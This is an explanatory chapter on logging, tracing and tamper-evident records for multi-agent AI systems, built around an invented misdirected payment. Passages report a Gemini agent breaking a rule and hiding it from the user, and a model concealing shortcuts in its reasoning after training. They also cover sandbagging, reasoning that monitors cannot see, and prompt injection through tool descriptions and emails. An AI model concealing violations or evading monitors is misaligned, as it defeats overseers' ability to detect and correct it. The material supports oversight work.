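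OpenTelemetry labels the conventions "Development", which means that fields may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Older recording software keeps using the earlier field names unless a developer switches it to the new ones, so two agents in one office may store the same fact under different names. Each log should include the version of the conventions it follows, because otherwise a search for the newer field name could miss half of the office's runs and still look complete.

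### What MCP leaves to its users

MCP leaves most record-keeping to the people who build and run the agents and tool servers. They decide whether to record a call, how much of its content to include and whether to note who authorised it.

Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the protocol's logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to the agent's side, as deprecated in the July 2026 release. It will keep working for at least a year, but developers should move to OpenTelemetry or, for servers on the same computer, to the plain text stream that programs use for error messages. The feature was never an audit log, because each server chose what to report. Its removal mainly means that the office can't expect its tools to send their logs along with their results.

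MCP specifies how to connect the records of both sides. A request can carry the identifiers of the current trace and span in its `_meta` field. If the bank's server reads them, it can attach its own spans to the office's trace, creating one timeline from the model's request to the booking of the transfer. MCP fixes the names of these identifiers but does not require developers to send them. The official Python software for MCP can create spans for requests, but Kludex (2026) explains in *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* that it records nothing until the user sets up OpenTelemetry.

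In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe credits the July release with giving companies central control over which agents may reach which systems, but objects that MCP still has no built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is right about logging, since a company can follow the protocol perfectly and still have no record of what its agents did. It is a little too strong on tracing, because the shared names solve a real problem for companies that record their calls.

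Two other features of the July release can mislead someone reading a log. A server may respond to a call by asking for more input, such as a confirmation from the user, and the agent's side then sends the original call again with the answer attached. A transfer that needed a confirmation therefore appears as two calls with the same account and amount, and a program that counts calls would report two payments. A server can also reply to a call with a reference to a longer task and deliver the result later, so a reviewer may miss the outcome. The log has to link repeated calls to each other and late results to the calls that started them.

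The release also requires requests sent over the web to include the tool's name in a header, which gateways can read without opening the rest of the request. A company can therefore easily keep a list of every tool call. The list would include make_transfer and the time of the call, but not the account number, which is in the part of the request that the gateway did not open.

### The deployer's log and the tool provider's log

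In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) first proposed keeping activity logs specifically for agents. They discussed three ways for society to learn where and how people use agents: identifiers that mark an agent's actions as its own, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Some scaffolds already logged certain actions, but Chan, Ezell and colleagues treated logs as evidence for investigators and raised the question of who should hold them. They presented the measures as options for further study and did not call for immediate adoption.

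Chan and colleagues suggest that both deployers and tool providers keep logs, because a deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's log may give more insight into the effects of the tool itself.

The bank's log for the wrong payment may contain the receiving account holder's name, the time the money left that account, and other customers' payments into it. If eleven other companies had paid the same account for the first time that week, only the bank could see the pattern.

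Either log can also be misleading without the other. The bank's log would show a transfer under the finance manager's login, as if she had made it herself. An identifier attached to the request could correct this. MCP requests now carry the name and version of the software that sends them. This would suggest to the bank that a program was involved, but it would not identify the agent or the run.

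How much to record depends on the risk. Chan and colleagues write that records can range from summaries or samples of an agent's behaviour to a complete log of everything it does, and they expect more detailed logs to cost more and intrude further on privacy. The office could keep full entries for every transfer and short ones for sorting newsletters. It should set the level of detail for each kind of action, since an agent that normally sorts newsletters may also have permission to send emails.

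Real-time monitoring does not replace record-keeping, because a monitor can examine an action, let it pass and store nothing. A vendor that advertises constant monitoring may therefore have no record to offer after an incident. Some model vendors also promise business customers not to keep their inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues give a figure for only one example, Google's option, which still kept logs for 72 hours. Most people would discover a wrong payment later than that, often when the real supplier sends a reminder, so the office needs its own copy of the logs.

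### How far to trust the reasoning trace

The log records what the payment agent did, but a reviewer will also want to know why, and the obvious place to look is the reasoning trace. Suppose the trace had read "The supplier has confirmed its new account", when the agent had only an email claiming that the account was new. The reviewer would see that the agent had mistaken a claim for a confirmation, which the call alone would not reveal. Labelling account numbers that come from emails could help prevent this mistake.

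A trace can also contradict the agent's final message. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, taken from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the model identified a rule in its system prompt and a way to comply with it, then broke the rule. It concealed the violation in its output to the user and discussed doing so in its reasoning. This is a single case, but it is a strong argument for storing the trace, because a log of only the final messages would have shown an agent that worked properly. METR's finding that monitors detected sandbagging much better with access to the reasoning also supports storing traces.

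However, a reasoning trace may omit what caused the action. The model's earlier reasoning is part of its input as it generates more text, so that reasoning can influence what it does next, but much of the model's computation never appears as text. For example, an instruction hidden in a tool's description could lead the payment agent to prefer account numbers from emails without being mentioned in the trace. A reviewer therefore can't rule out such an instruction just because the trace shows no sign of it.

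Training can widen this gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who had searched only the reasoning traces would have wrongly concluded that the model's behaviour was improving.

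In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This evidence comes from one run that was not part of any production model, so the figures may not carry over to the models that offices use. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the traces remained worth reading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Customers usually can't check how a developer trained a model, so they could reasonably ask before relying on its traces.

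Models can also do more than before without writing anything down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, finds that many of the properties that make agents easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

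The times measure how hard the problems are for people, and mathematics may differ from office work. Still, the result matters most for difficult tasks, because a model that has to write down its steps to solve a problem leaves a fairly informative trace, and fewer problems now require this. For simple decisions, the trace was probably never very reliable. A clerk can choose which account to pay in a few seconds, so even an older model could have done it without writing down its reasons.

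Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government agencies to document an agent's reasoning through its chain of thought. Keeping this text is sensible, because it takes little effort and sometimes reveals a misunderstanding that no other record contains. But the advice seems too optimistic, because the text is better evidence of what the agent wrote than of why it acted. An agency that files it as the explanation of a decision may leave out the real cause.

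A useful record keeps the agent's reasoning trace unedited and notes whether it is complete, because some vendors return only a summary. A reviewer can then separate the statements that other records can confirm from those they can't. For example, a reviewer can check "I looked up the supplier" by looking for a call to the lookup tool in the log, but no log entry can confirm the reason given in "I paid because the amount was below the limit."

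To test a statement of the second kind, the office can repeat the step with a changed context. It would need the stored prompt, the same model version and settings, and the test copy of the bank's server. If it suspects a sentence in the transfer tool's description, it could run the step twenty times with the sentence and twenty times without it, since a model's output varies between runs. If the agent paid the new account in nineteen of the runs with the sentence and four of the runs without it, the sentence very probably influenced the payment, whether or not the reasoning trace mentioned it.

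## Recording interactions between agents

To find the source of the account number in the wrong payment, a reviewer has to trace it from the payment agent through the coordinator to the invoice agent.

Suppose the invoice agent noticed that the account in the email was new and sent the coordinator the invoice details, describing the account as "ending in 4471, unverified". The coordinator condensed this into a task for the payment agent that left out the word "unverified": pay invoice 2291, 4,800 euros, to the supplier's account ending in 4471.

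Each log looks fine on its own. The invoice agent gave a correct warning, and the payment agent carried out an ordinary request below its limit. The coordinator's outgoing message reads like any other payment task. The mistake becomes visible only when someone compares the message the coordinator received with the one it sent. How far the reviewer gets depends on the records available:

| Records | What the reviewer can establish |
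|---|---|
| Payment agent's log | The task did not mention that the account was unverified |
| Invoice agent's log | The agent sent the warning |
| Both logs, with a link between the tasks | The word disappeared in the coordinator |
| Prompt that the coordinator's scaffold sent to its model | Whether the model ever received the word |
| Coordinator's system prompt and scaffold code | Whether the office had asked for a summary without such remarks |

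The right repair depends on the last two rows. If the scaffold cut the word before the model read the message, the office has to fix the code. If the model left it out, the office could change the prompt, but it would be safer to send the account's status as a separate field that code copies unchanged. If the system prompt asked only for the invoice number, amount and account, the coordinator followed its instructions and the office made the mistake.

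### What an interaction record contains

An interaction record describes one exchange between two agents, whereas the log entries within one agent describe its own steps. For the message from the coordinator to the payment agent, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | Coordinator, configuration 7, run 8840 |
| Receiver | Payment agent, configuration 12, run 8841 |
| Identity check | Coordinator's credential matched the office's list |
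| Full message | "Pay invoice 2291, 4,800 euros, to the supplier's account ending in 4471" |
| Task and parent task | Task P-517, which the coordinator requested while working on task C-204 |
| Authority passed on | None; the payment agent used its own permission |
| Data attached | None; the coordinator did not forward the email |
| Acceptance or refusal | Accepted at 10:32:07 |
| Result | Completed, with the bank's reference number |

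The parent task links this record to the one for the invoice agent's message. Without it, a reviewer would have to match the two by invoice number, which fails if the coordinator combines several invoices into one payment.

The office should keep records of refusals as carefully as records of acceptances. If the payment agent had refused to pay an unverified account, and the coordinator had then succeeded by resending the request without the word "unverified", the second request would look harmless to anyone who couldn't see the refusal.

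Both agents should record the exchange, because the message received may differ from the one sent. Software between them can shorten a long message or drop an attachment. Australia's government standard also has rules on data exchange, which are another reason to know exactly what passed between agents.

### The delegation chain

A delegation chain is the series of people and agents through which authority reaches the agent that acts. A useful record of each link includes who gave the authority, who received it, which action it covers, its limit, when it expires and whether the receiver may pass it on.

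In the purchasing office, the payment agent acts with the finance manager's stored login, so any agent that can send it a task can use her rights to transfer up to 5,000 euros. It would be better to tie the authority to the task. For example, the finance manager could allow the coordinator to have invoice 2291 paid by the end of the day, up to 4,800 euros and only to an account in the supplier database. The bank's log would still show her login, but the office could trace the payment to a specific permission. That permission would also not have covered the transfer to the new account.

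Agents that exchange tasks through the A2A protocol can request authority during a task. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets an agent that needs a credential or a person's approval set its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explain what it needs. If the agent that requested the task is working for someone else, it can do the same with its own task, so that the request travels up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. For a transfer of 6,000 euros, the payment agent could pause its task, the coordinator could pause its own, and the finance manager would receive the request. If the coordinator again dropped "unverified" when summarising the request, she would approve the transfer without information she needed.

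The specification advises agents to receive credentials outside the A2A exchange, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them. This leaves a gap in the record, because the agent receiving the credential may continue as soon as it arrives, and the agent that requested the task may not learn when that happened. The office therefore has to log the approval where the finance manager gives it.

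AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A does not define what such a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY presents its own identity system as part of the solution, but the specification does leave authorisation rules to each implementation. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) adds that the paused state does not itself authorise anything, and that an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task.

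### A2A Agent Cards

Google launched A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the protocol moved in August 2026 to that foundation, which also hosts MCP.

An A2A Agent Card is a machine-readable file that an agent's provider publishes, usually at a standard web address. Other agents use it to find out what the agent offers and how to reach it. Every card has a name, a description, a version, one or more addresses, the accepted types of input and output, and a list of skills. It can also name the provider and the credentials the agent requires. A skill on the payment agent's card might look like this:

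```json
{
  "id": "pay-invoice",
  "name": "Pay supplier invoices",
  "description": "Transfers the invoiced amount to the supplier.",
  "tags": ["payments", "invoices"]
}
```

The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and defines them as behaviour the agent is likely to succeed at. The card has no standard field for a success rate, a known failure or the tested configuration. The skill above would be worded the same whether the office had run 200 tests with changed accounts or none. A provider can link to further documentation, which could include an evaluation record, but someone still has to check that the record covers the version on the card.

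A2A does not give skills a fixed meaning. Ghumare notes that they consist of names, tags and examples, so developers must rely on a model's judgment or their own rules to match a task to an agent. If a coordinator chooses between two payment agents, the record should therefore include the agent cards it read and its reason for choosing one.

A provider can sign its card. It removes the signature field, puts the rest of the file into a fixed format, and computes a signature with a private key that only the provider should have. A client repeats the formatting and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the content has not changed since someone with the private key signed it.

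Signing an agent's card protects against tampering and forgery. AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, explains that anyone who can alter or replace a card can redirect calls to another host, remove a requirement for credentials or advertise abilities the agent lacks. Ghumare describes fake cards that copy a trusted card and change only the address. However, signing and checking are both optional, and signing offers no protection unless someone checks the signature.

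Even when the signature is valid, the client has to decide whether the key belongs to a company it trusts, because a fraudster can sign a fake card with his own key. An old card may still pass the check after the provider has changed the agent, and a provider can sign a false or merely optimistic description. The office should store the card, the result of the check, the key's identifier and the date. It should also record which login it used, since a provider may show logged-in clients a more detailed card.

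### Tasks and contexts

When one agent sends another a message, the receiving agent either answers directly or creates a task. It gives each new task a unique identifier and returns this to the sender, so both sides can store it. A task passes through states such as submitted, working and completed. It can also fail, or the receiving agent can reject it. *Life of a Task*, part of the A2A documentation, adds that a finished task cannot restart. To correct a payment, the coordinator would have to begin a new task and could cite the old one in its message.

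A context identifier groups related tasks and messages, for example all the work on one supplier's invoices. The receiving agent normally generates it, so the coordinator's exchanges with the invoice agent and the payment agent will probably have different context identifiers. A search for one identifier would then miss the exchanges with the other agent. A task also has no standard field for its parent task, so the office has to add that link, perhaps in the field for custom metadata.

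The role in an A2A message shows only whether the requesting or responding side sent it. The sender's identity depends on credentials that travel with the web request, so the receiver has to log whom it identified if the messages are to serve as interaction records.

The specification also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep every message in a task's history. It allows agents to discard passing remarks and messages from before the task began, and it warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information. Results should instead go into artifacts, the documents or data that a task produces. The invoice agent should put "unverified" in an artifact, as a field next to the account number. If the word appeared only in a status message such as "Done, but the account is unverified", the coordinator could receive the correct artifact and miss the warning.

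According to Ghumare, the default store in the A2A software keeps tasks in the computer's working memory, so a restart erases even complete tasks. This is fine for a demonstration, but the office should switch to a database before it lets agents pay anyone.

### Trace identifiers across systems

Within one agent, spans that share a trace identifier show which operation led to which. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, extends this to different systems by defining a header that travels with each request:

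```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0b94d2a85f3360be19c47fa2d815-a41f96d20c7b35e8-01
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 characters identify the whole trace, and the 16 after those identify the span that made the call. The last two digits show, among other things, whether the caller may have recorded the trace. A receiving agent that follows the standard creates its own span under the same trace identifier, records the caller's span as the parent, and puts its own span identifier in the header when it makes its own calls, so the spans form a tree.

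Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends passing these headers on but does not require it. A later version of the guidance, *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, also recommends logging on both sides of an exchange. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, gives a practical example in which one agent delegates a question to another through A2A and the work of both appears in a single trace.

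Suppose the office rents its payment agent from another company, whose software ignores the header and starts its own trace. The office's trace contains a single span of about nine seconds for the call to the payment agent, with no record of what happened during the call. The other company has detailed spans but no link to the invoice agent's message. The reviewer can still join the two sets of records with the A2A task identifier, because both companies have it. If the payment agent answered without creating a task, the reviewer can use the original message's identifier instead, provided both companies stored it.

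These identifiers cover only one exchange. If the rented agent passes the work to a third company, only the agent's own records can connect the office's task to that company's task. The office's contract with the provider should therefore specify which identifiers the provider will store, how long it will keep them and how quickly it will supply them after an incident.

An agent can also forward the header without adding its own span. The bank's span would then name the coordinator's span as its parent, and a reviewer could conclude that the coordinator had called the bank directly. An agent may thus be missing from a joined trace without leaving a visible gap, so it helps to compare the trace with the list of agents that should have taken part.

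Even a complete set of trace headers does not transfer logs between companies. Aion's A2A extension for tracing has the caller send trace information forward and instructs servers not to return it in their responses. The logs can be combined only in a shared monitoring system, which two companies may not have. A trace identifier also does not prove who sent a request, because any sender can write any number into the header. A Kubernetes proposal for monitoring networks of agents uses a related header, W3C Baggage, to pass along an identifier for the user who delegated authority. This makes records easier to search, but an agent in the middle of the chain could change the identifier, so a reviewer should compare it with the record of the identity check.

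### Causal order

To explain a joint failure, a reviewer has to know which events could have affected which. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, gave a definition in 1978 that does not depend on clocks. Event a precedes event b, written a → b, in any of these cases:

- both occur in the same agent, and a comes first
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message
- there is an event c such that a → c and c → b

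If neither event precedes the other, they are concurrent, and neither could have influenced the other through the recorded messages. If one does precede the other, it could have influenced the other but didn't necessarily do so, because the payment agent may have received a message that didn't affect what it did.

Timestamps can suggest a different order. In a variation on the example, the invoice agent finds a second email, in which the real supplier denies having changed banks, and sends the coordinator a warning. The coordinator's log dates the arrival of the warning to 10:32:02, and the payment agent's log dates the transfer to 10:32:11. It looks as if the coordinator had nine seconds to stop the payment and did nothing. The full set of events corrects this impression:

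| Event | Time in that agent's log | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent sends the invoice details | 10:31:58 | 1 |
| Coordinator receives them | 10:31:44 | 2 |
| Coordinator sends the payment task | 10:31:51 | 3 |
| Payment agent receives it | 10:32:07 | 4 |
| Payment agent makes the transfer | 10:32:11 | 5 |
| Payment agent sends the result | 10:32:16 | 6 |
| Coordinator receives the result | 10:32:01 | 7 |
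| Invoice agent sends the warning | 10:32:16 | 2 |
| Coordinator receives the warning | 10:32:02 | 8 |

The payment agent made the transfer and then sent its result to the coordinator, which received the result before it received the warning. The transfer therefore happened before the warning arrived, whatever the clocks show, so the coordinator could not have used the warning to stop the transfer.

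The impossible times can also be used to estimate the error. The coordinator seems to have received the result 15 seconds before the payment agent sent it, so the coordinator's clock must be at least about 15 seconds behind the payment agent's. The payment task seems to have taken 16 seconds to arrive, and it can't have arrived before the coordinator sent it, so the coordinator's clock is at most about 16 seconds behind. The warning actually arrived six or seven seconds after the transfer.

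The last column shows Lamport's method for numbering events. Each agent keeps a counter, adds one for every event and attaches the number to its messages. When an agent receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the attached number. If a → b, then a always has the lower number, but a lower number does not imply that a → b. For example, sending the warning has the number 2 and the transfer has 5, yet the two events are concurrent. Keeping a separate count for every agent, known as a vector clock, removes this ambiguity but adds data to each message.

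A small office probably needs neither kind of counter. If each agent numbers its own log entries and stores the identifier of every message it sends or receives, software can rebuild the causal order later. A2A helps a little because it requires agents to deliver a task's updates in the order they generated them. It also prescribes a common time format, with milliseconds where available, but this doesn't synchronize the agents' clocks.

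### Why systems of several agents fail

The dropped word is an invented example, but researchers have found similar failures in real systems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. They looked for the causes of failure because several agents working together often performed hardly better on benchmarks than one.

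The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* identifies 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 runs. It groups them into problems with the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. The paper comes with a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated runs. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, this kappa would mean they agreed in 94% of cases.

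*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an earlier version with just over 200 runs, 41.8% of failures concerned system specification, 36.9% misalignment between agents and 21.3% verification. Failures between agents were common but not the largest group, so interaction records supplement good descriptions of the individual agents rather than replace them. The shares depend on the seven frameworks and their tasks and don't show how often a system fails.

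The dropped word fits more than one entry on the list. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework that uses the same categories, describes "information withholding" as a failure to share critical data across agents, which matches what the coordinator did. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also lists missing or incomplete verification and failure to ask for clarification, and a reviewer could apply either to the payment agent. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure for this reason. If an incident form has room for only one cause, the reviewer has to leave out part of the explanation.

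*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the case closest to the office's mistake. Agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. It is only one case, but it shows how uncertainty can be lost as work passes from one agent to the next.

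### Which agent caused the failure, and when

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether a language model can find the agent and step responsible for a failure by reading the logs. The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems for particular questions, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. The questions came from two benchmarks of realistic tasks such as searching the web.

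The researchers define a decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. For agent i acting at step t of a failed run:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if correcting that step would have turned the failure into a success, and 0 if not

The correction leaves everything before step t unchanged and assumes that the later steps adapt correctly. If several errors are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause.

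Three experts spent about 84 hours in total applying this definition to the logs, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments and discussed these cases until they agreed. They did not rerun the systems, so the correct answers in the dataset are careful opinions about what would have happened.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to the model GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, judged one step after another until it found an error, or repeatedly decided which half of the log contained the error. When the model also knew the correct answer to the original question, it identified the right agent or step in these shares of cases:

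| Method | Agent, assembled systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, assembled systems | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, probably because the model could compare what all the agents had done. In the assembled systems, however, it was worse than random choice at finding the step. Long logs were especially hard, and the three methods almost never found the exact step in runs of 93 to 130 steps.

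The model did better with a combination of methods, first reading the whole log to decide which agent made the error and then checking only that agent's steps. Averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the task, this raised the share of cases in which it identified the right step on Magentic-One from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used 70% more tokens than checking every step. Switching to the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 brought no consistent improvement. For many purposes an approximate location is enough, and when the model read the whole log at once, it came within five steps of the error in 43% of cases.

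GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do considerably better on the same logs. There are also newer methods. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites RAFFLES, which attributes faults by reasoning about the log, and *DCFA* (2026) borrows ideas from causal analysis. *DCFA* still identifies a critical research gap in understanding why and how agent systems depart from their intended path.

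The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest using a model to decide where a person should look first, not to assign blame for one payment. All three methods were often wrong about single runs of Magentic-One, but they correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across the runs. An office with a hundred failed runs could use such a count to choose which agent to improve.

In the example, the coordinator's summary is a decisive error because the definition assumes that the payment agent would have reacted correctly to the word "unverified". The payment agent's failure to look up the supplier's bank details is also decisive, but it came later, so the coordinator counts as the cause. The finance manager might still want to repair the payment agent first, since a check there would also catch wrong account numbers from other sources. The method can only choose among agents,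 so it could never identify the office's mistake of having no rule for new accounts.

The office can test whether the missing word mattered by repeating the payment agent's step with and without it, as it would for a suspicious sentence in a tool's description. If the agent pays every time, including the word would probably not have prevented the wrong payment.

### Shared files and memory

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging a message. Suppose the office keeps supplier details in a shared spreadsheet. The coordinator opens it to correct a phone number. Meanwhile, the invoice agent adds the new account and marks it "unverified". The coordinator then fills in the account from the latest invoice in the copy it opened earlier and saves that copy, which deletes the mark. The next agent to read the spreadsheet finds an account with no warning. Here, no agent left the word out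 of a summary, and no message shows its removal.

Systems of several agents commonly include memory and files through which agents can pass information to each other. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes long-term memory and a persistent file system in its list of 25 capabilities for such systems. The list also includes collecting and connecting logs from every layer. However, a trace identifier in a web header is not automatically copied into a file, so if an agent reads the file the following week, its work will normally be recorded under a new trace.

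The solution is to treat writing to a shared file like sending a message, and reading it like receiving one. Each time an agent writes to the file, the system saves a numbered version with the agent's run and the trace identifier. Each time an agent reads the file, the log records the version it received. The causal order then extends through the file, because the write precedes the read, and everything before the write precedes everything after the read. In the spreadsheet example, the log would show that the coordinator read version 31, the invoice agent saved version 32, and the coordinator saved version 33 from its old copy. Software could also have rejected the last save because the coordinator had not read version 32.

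For memory, the same method uses the record of who wrote and retrieved each entry. The method works only in places the office controls. Agents with internet access can leave information on a public page or, as in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, use a message board. The office can't make a public website record who read what, but it can log every page its own agents open or change. If two agents that should have no contact keep visiting the same page, a reviewer should look at what they wrote there.

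## Keeping records complete, unaltered and private

Even with the logs of all three agents side by side, a reviewer has to decide how far to trust them. Someone at the office may have edited an entry, or the payment agent may have made a second transfer that no log contains. The model vendor may also have deleted its copy before anyone noticed the mistake. Each of these problems needs a different remedy:

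| Property | Meaning | What serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The log contains every relevant event | A second record from outside the agent, compared with the first |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them | Hash chain, latest hash stored elsewhere, append-only storage |
| Authenticity | The entries come from the stated source | Signatures, with a key the agent can't reach |
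| Availability | A reviewer can obtain and read the entries when needed | Retention periods, backups, safe storage of decryption keys |

Vendors who advertise "tamper-proof logs" usually offer only integrity and authenticity. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) advises buyers to ask them which record the agent does not write.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, software computes the hash of each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

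h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two texts. The first record has no predecessor, so the software needs a fixed starting value h_0. The open-source recorder *halo-record* uses 64 zeros.

Suppose the log of the payment run has three records. After the fraud comes to light, somebody changes the account in the second record to the supplier's real one, so that the bank appears to have misdirected the money. With shortened, invented hashes, the chain changes like this:

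| Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| r_1: model requests a transfer to the account ending in 4471 | h_1 = 5c1e | 5c1e |
| r_2: scaffold sends the transfer to the account ending in 4471 | h_2 = a07b | d94f |
| r_3: bank accepts the transfer | h_3 = 38e2 | 71c6 |

The third hash changes even though the third record is the same, because h_2 is used to calculate it. If the editor changes only the text of r_2, a reviewer who recalculates the hashes gets d94f where the log has a07b. If the editor replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to h_3. To hide the edit, the editor must recalculate every hash to the end of the log, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain is then consistent again and ends in 71c6, so only someone who kept 38e2 elsewhere can show that the log has changed.

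The office could email the latest hash and the number of entries to its accountant every evening. That one hash is enough to protect all the entries before it. The number of entries helps because a log with its last entries cut off is still a valid, shorter chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a security system for agents whose log, when tested, detected edited entries but not entries deleted from the end.

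Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare places to deposit the hash. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. Two companies that trust the same outsider can use a timestamping service or a public log. Publishing the hash on a blockchain makes sense when the companies have not agreed on a neutral party in advance. The office already has an accountant, so it does not need a blockchain. Using assumed fees and one hash per 100 events, they project costs per 100,000 events of $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network.

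Entries written since the last deposit remain unprotected. With a deposit every evening, someone could still rewrite that day's payments in the afternoon.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions. This prevents accidental changes and most attacks by a compromised agent, but an administrator may be able to switch it off. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that append-only logs in general still require a reviewer to trust the operator if the operator runs the log.

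A signature also shows who produced the log, as it does for an A2A Agent Card. The recording software signs either each entry or only the latest hash. An outsider who rewrites the log can recalculate the hash chain but can't forge the signatures. The office holds the private key, so it could sign a rewritten log itself, but it couldn't change the hash in the accountant's mailbox.

A check can fail even when nobody has tampered with the records. The developers of *waxseal*, another open-source tool, describe a system that began hashing additional fields without marking the change of format, so every old entry failed verification. Each entry should therefore include its format version.

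### What an intact log can still leave out

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. The documentation of *arcaeon_ledger* calls a false entry in such a chain "a hallucination with a checksum". For example, if the scaffold logs "account confirmed" when no lookup took place, the entry will pass every later check.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and made its scaffold falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger outside the scaffold exposed the falsehood in each.

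Logs can also lose entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the scaffold refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Such gaps, some caused by rejected tool arguments, appeared in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues compared with their ledger, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

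Mechanical comparison with the ledger detected altered records much better than careful reading did. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. On a later set of runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, the mechanical comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

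Zhao gives a logical reason why stronger seals cannot replace a second record. In one possible version of September, the payment agent made only the transfers in its log. In another, it also made a forbidden transfer that the log omits. The log is the same in both cases, so it cannot show on its own that every transfer followed the rules. A single genuine violation would disprove that claim, but confirming the claim requires an independent record that would contain any transfer missing from the agent's log.

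For payments, the bank statement is such a record. The office should compare it with the agent's log in both directions. A transfer that appears only on the statement means the log is incomplete, and one that appears only in the log either failed or never happened.

This comparison is harder to interpret because the payment agent uses the finance manager's login, and she may have made the extra transfer herself. Zhao describes a similar invented case, in which a correctly signed log contains three emails but the mail server recorded four from the same account. Either the agent or a person could have sent the fourth. The office can avoid this ambiguity by giving the payment agent its own login.

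### Who should write the log

An agent that can edit its own log might delete entries while tidying a folder, or because an email contained a hidden instruction to do so. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep their logs in a simple file that malicious tools can overwrite. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary computer, where the core of the operating system writes the audit trail.

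The usual advice is to put the log out of the agent's reach. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) keeps both the log store and the signing key outside the tools the agent can call. *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (Darinor, 2026) recommends giving the recording software a login that can add entries but not read, change or delete them, and giving reviewers a separate one.

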